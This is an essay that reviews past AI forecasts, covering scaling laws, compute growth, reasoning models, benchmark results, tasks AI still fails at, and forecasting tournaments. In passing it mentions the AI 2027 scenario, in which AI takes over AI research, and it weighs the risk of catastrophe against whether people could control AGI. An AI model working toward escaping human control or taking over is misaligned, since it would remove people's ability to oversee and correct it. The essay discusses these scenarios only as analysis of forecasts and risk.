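Some of these grades rest on weak evidence. Cotra's remark about poor writing concerned research papers, so it is only weak evidence about fiction, and scoring philosophical arguments is only part of what a peer reviewer does. Five of the ten predictions can't be graded at either date. Of the other five, the one about apps did best and the one about films was clearly too early. Five predictions are too few to tell whether Ngo's confidence was justified, since someone who is a little over 50% sure of each of ten predictions should expect to get several wrong.

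Ngo did better in predicting that humans would keep four advantages over AI through the end of 2025, since all four seem to have lasted. He also predicted that neural networks would prove at least one new theorem by then. That prediction was easy to meet, and AlphaTensor arguably met it in 2022 by finding a shortcut for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Within a year of the end of 2025, however, AI's proofs had cast doubt on one of the four human advantages.

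### The four domains since 2022

In 2022 the best video generators made silent clips a few seconds long. Cotra's January forecast gave about an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a four-minute video with at least two characters, a somewhat coherent plot and no glaring visual faults. By August several startups seemed to be selling this, but when she asked two AI models for the best examples, they returned simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She thought the forecast was still on track, and wouldn't have been very surprised by a ten-minute film of festival quality by the end of the year.

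In games, the interesting question is now whether a general-purpose model can learn an unfamiliar game as it plays. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra considered close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game with less written about it for a model to memorise, was harder. Even with software built specially for the game, agents in one project won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. Cotra thought a top player would do far better after 50 hours of practice.

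AI advanced most in mathematics. In 2025, AI models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest. In July 2026, several systems got a perfect 42 out of 42. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that passed formal proof checkers. Cotra had given AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal in 2026. She decided that it had done so "in spirit", although several people told her that agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone.

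Ngo's scale does not fit these results well. He listed novel scientific discoveries under the 1-month AGI, and his rule put that level many years away. Yet the same year's models could not reliably do everything on his 1-hour list. He had told a commenter that AI would master month-long tasks at different times, though closer together than people otherwise expected, but so far those times have been very far apart.

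### Tasks beyond AI

The essay claims that it has become hard to name a task AI can't do. In some ways this is easier to dispute now, because people have started testing AI on whole jobs, even though AI's progress since 2023 should have strengthened the claim.

Cotra's example is a wedding for 100 guests. The AI would have to find a venue within the budget, negotiate with caterers and photographers, track replies, keep a seating chart and schedule the toasts. In August she thought this was far beyond AI agents because they lacked reliability and judgement. She argued that people would pay for such a service, so she would have heard if an AI had planned a wedding from start to finish. She was less sure about a child's birthday party for about 20. AI seemed able to handle every part of it, but she knew of no documented case. This weakness in carrying out plans already appears in the notes on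 Ngo's essay.

Manual work is another obvious candidate. When Cotra considered in January whether AI systems could keep themselves running without people, she counted only about 10,000 humanoid robots in current production. That count doesn't show how skilled the robots are, but so few can't be doing much of the world's lifting and cleaning.

AI research is a less obvious candidate, since it is the field AI developers know best. In January Cotra thought that if a company fired all its human technical staff and left the work to AI, technical progress "would basically grind to a halt". She gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could do this and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In August she found that AI was reaching her task milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, so her January judgement may be out of date. But Newsroom America reported in November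 that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Tests of everyday office work have had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Are the showcase tasks the easy ones to check?

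These failures support the objection that judging AI by showcase examples, as the essay does, leads people to overestimate it elsewhere. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can mark each attempt. The tasks that make good demonstrations, such as proofs, games and programs, are largely the ones that suit this training. Naam argues that machine-marked benchmarks have the same bias, because they favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones that make up real jobs. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended ones. Cotra, who worries that AI progress could soon accelerate sharply, concedes part of the point. She chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and says this also made them disproportionately easy for AI.

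METR's evidence fits the objection too. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The 2026 results show that a task can be easy to check and still very hard to do, and it would be odd to dismiss the answer to an open research question because a computer can confirm it. METR also found similar exponential trends in domains other than software, though from different starting levels.

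Checkability probably doesn't fully explain the failures either, because the time and money each attempt takes may matter as much. AI agents can try many routes to a proof, and a proof checker rejects the failed ones at almost no cost. Testing an idea for training a model takes an expensive experiment, and couples won't let an AI practise catering at their weddings. If so, AI should improve fastest at open-ended work that someone can simulate accurately and inexpensively. Such a simulation is more likely for AI research, where the experiments already run on computers, than for catering.

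## Was scale the cause, and did anyone see it coming?

Whether AI will soon manage the jobs it still fails at depends partly on what has driven its progress so far. Ngo mainly credits compute, which he claims grew a millionfold in a decade. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected data on 123 milestone systems. Until about 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with improvements in chips. It then began doubling about every six months, which amounts to a millionfold increase over a decade, so Ngo's figure has roughly the right order of magnitude.

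Other counts gave very different rates. An OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while a later analysis found that doubling took more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses treated two trends as one. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies trained a few systems on about 100 times the usual amount of compute. Compute for these systems then doubled about every ten months. But there are fewer than 20 of them, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that they form a separate group.

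Growth in training compute has not slowed since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Companies have achieved this mostly by spending more. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, and multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold growth in compute.

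Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs can't keep growing fivefold a year without using an ever larger share of the chips.

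### What the extra compute bought

The best-known evidence that compute improves language models is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found that loss falls along a power law as training grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, gives the general form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that more compute can't lower, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. For language models α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the loss above the floor, and a million times the compute leaves 10^(−0.3), or about half.

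A million times the compute only halves the loss, but loss is a logarithm of probability, so even a modest fall can mean a much better guess. If a model's loss drops from 4 to 2, the probability it typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 2% to about 14%.

However, the law predicts only a model's loss, not which abilities the model will have at that loss, which was part of Marcus's complaint. The slope also differs between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem.

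*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also found that a language model's precise design settings mattered little compared with its overall scale, which bears directly on what Ngo says about algorithms. Google's Parti, described in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), provides a similar test for images. It turns a picture into a string of tokens and learns to predict them from a caption, much as a language model predicts text. All its main parts are standard transformers, the network design behind most language models. Google trained it at four sizes, up to 20 billion parameters, and as it grew, its pictures consistently improved and matched their captions better.

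Newer image generators usually differed from older ones in both size and method, but the Parti models differed only in size. Comparing them shows that scale can improve pictures a great deal with a method that scales, but it can't show how good a 20-billion-parameter version of the 2014 method would have been.

Ngo's remark about theory has held up well. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) that scaling laws substantially guided progress even though no existing theory could predict their exponents for any modern language model. They offer the first theory that can, for the case where data is the bottleneck. It uses two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. Its predictions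 closely matched experiments with small models, but engineers had already been relying on the laws for about six years.

### Better methods

Over the same years, better methods reduced the compute needed to reach a given result in both image recognition and language modeling by about tenfold every two years, or a little over threefold a year. Training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Together, the two had the same effect as increasing compute roughly 13- to 16-fold a year with no change in methods. Measured in doublings, better methods supplied a little over two-fifths of that growth. Scale contributed more, but by a much smaller margin than Ngo's emphasis on compute would lead a reader to expect.

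That calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and at least one important improvement doesn't. Developers with a fixed amount of compute have to choose between a bigger model and more training text. Under OpenAI's 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. At 10²³ operations, the rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule, the developer would increase both by about the same factor.

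*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much compute a developer saves by switching from the first rule to the second. The two rules diverge more as models grow, so the switch saves more for a company training a very large model than for a university training a small one. Because the method's value depended on the scale, it makes little sense in this case to ask how much of the progress came from scale and how much from the method.

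Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, are a harder case for Ngo. Developers give an ordinary language model problems with checkable answers, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the chains of reasoning that led to correct ones. The finished model reasons at length before it replies and tends to do better when it has longer to think. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best available models have improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

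Larger training runs probably don't explain most of that difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, probably spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement-learning stage of its first well-known reasoning model, R1. The best guess in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Companies keep these figures secret, so the guess is very uncertain. If it is right, AI improved quickly during a year in which the largest training runs hardly grew.

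How much this counts against Ngo's claim depends on what scaling means. If it means training the same kind of model with more compute, reasoning models are an important exception, because a change of method more than doubled the pace. They fit better with a looser claim, that progress comes from simple, general methods that can use a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and developers could apply far more compute to it once they saw that it worked. But the looser claim is harder to refute, because almost any successful method will look scalable in hindsight.

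### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Ngo's claim that few experts saw the progress coming is hard to check for most of the decade, because few people wrote down forecasts precise enough to score. One of the better tests began near the end of the decade, in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, and his research group created a contest in which 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The first deadline was 30 June 2022.

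| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Labelling photographs altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly fast. The new record appeared on the day of the deadline, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the contest had closed a day earlier. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 record was already higher than the group thought likely for 2026.

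Forecasters had underestimated language models in particular. Results on the two vision benchmarks fell within the range they considered plausible. On the altered photographs, AI did slightly worse than they expected, so they had if anything been too hopeful about making networks hard to fool.

The money may not have motivated much effort, since the average payout was about $80 per benchmark. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a larger test, a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the result that occurred on MATH a 9.3% chance, and the experts gave it 21.4%. For a gold-medal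 performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

Across those two questions and two language benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress. The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they predicted that machines would remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. So a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain why they underestimated AI.

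Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that extended existing trends. This is only weak support for extrapolating as Ngo's essay does. An algorithm that predicted no change did just as well by that test, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of AI benchmark results had become fairly accurate by 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do that year. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The respondents were slightly too optimistic about AI's ability to fix software and too pessimistic about its ability to use a computer. Their one large miss was in cybersecurity, where they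 expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast involved some luck. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 had a median about 30% below the eventual score, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% above it. These errors largely cancelled out in the overall median.

People who made bolder predictions tended to overshoot in 2025. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. When its creators graded it in early 2026, they found that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the forecasts graded in the collection *2025 in AI predictions* were also too high, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human during 2025. But the collection can't show whether experts in general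 were too optimistic because, as it acknowledges, people who expect little to happen seldom make notable short-term predictions.

In 2026 the errors were mostly underestimates. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

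Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who had predicted something like this, and Todd recalls that Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

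Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed it would partly fall back to its earlier rate. He had also tended to misjudge gains in benchmark scores by treating a step from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, when on the steep early part of a curve it is as big as one from 10% to 20%. The same choice between adding and multiplying makes it hard to extend the ImageNet record.

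Todd's verdict and the more flattering results for 2025 are compatible because they concern different people and periods. The 421 survey respondents were hardly a sample of expert opinion. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's own newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI also moved faster in 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that by August AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, a scenario they had helped to create.

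Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. This surprised them, even though they were among the forecasters most inclined to expect fast progress. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then.

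Ngo was right that AI tends to progress faster than experts forecast, though 2025 was a partial exception. The evidence is much better for the years since 2021 than for the decade the essay covers.

### Foresight and fear of AGI

Ngo adds that people who foresaw the progress often also warn that AGI threatens human existence. Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated long-term risks, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare those estimates with their short-term accuracy. It found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently in their views on extinction.

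This is awkward for Ngo's argument, though it doesn't quite test it. The accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and a person could be excellent on AI and poor on hydrogen. A correlation based only on the AI questions would be more relevant, but it would rest on very few results. Comparing worried people with sceptics slightly favours Ngo. In a separate exercise, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group were all experts, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than experts had in the tournament. But the organisers chose those 22 people because they disagreed, so they may not be typical of either group.

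The survey for 2025 shows that worried people can forecast AI well. Three-quarters of its respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But too few respondents were unworried to show whether worried people forecast more accurately than others. Epoch AI compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and found no significant difference in their scores on the benchmark questions.

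A forecast of catastrophe also needs more than a forecast of ability:

P(catastrophe from AGI) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, given AGI)

Suppose two people each think AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century, but one puts the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 50% and the other at 1%. Their overall estimates are 45% and 0.9%. They could agree on every benchmark for years without narrowing that gap, because the chance of catastrophe given AGI depends largely on whether people could control such a system and how governments and companies would respond. Forecasters can also learn from their benchmark predictions, which are scored within a year or so, but they get no such feedback on predictions of human extinction.

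Even over a single year, people who were good at predicting benchmarks were not reliably good at predicting AI's effects. The respondents who predicted FrontierMath results so well expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would change its rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which it did.
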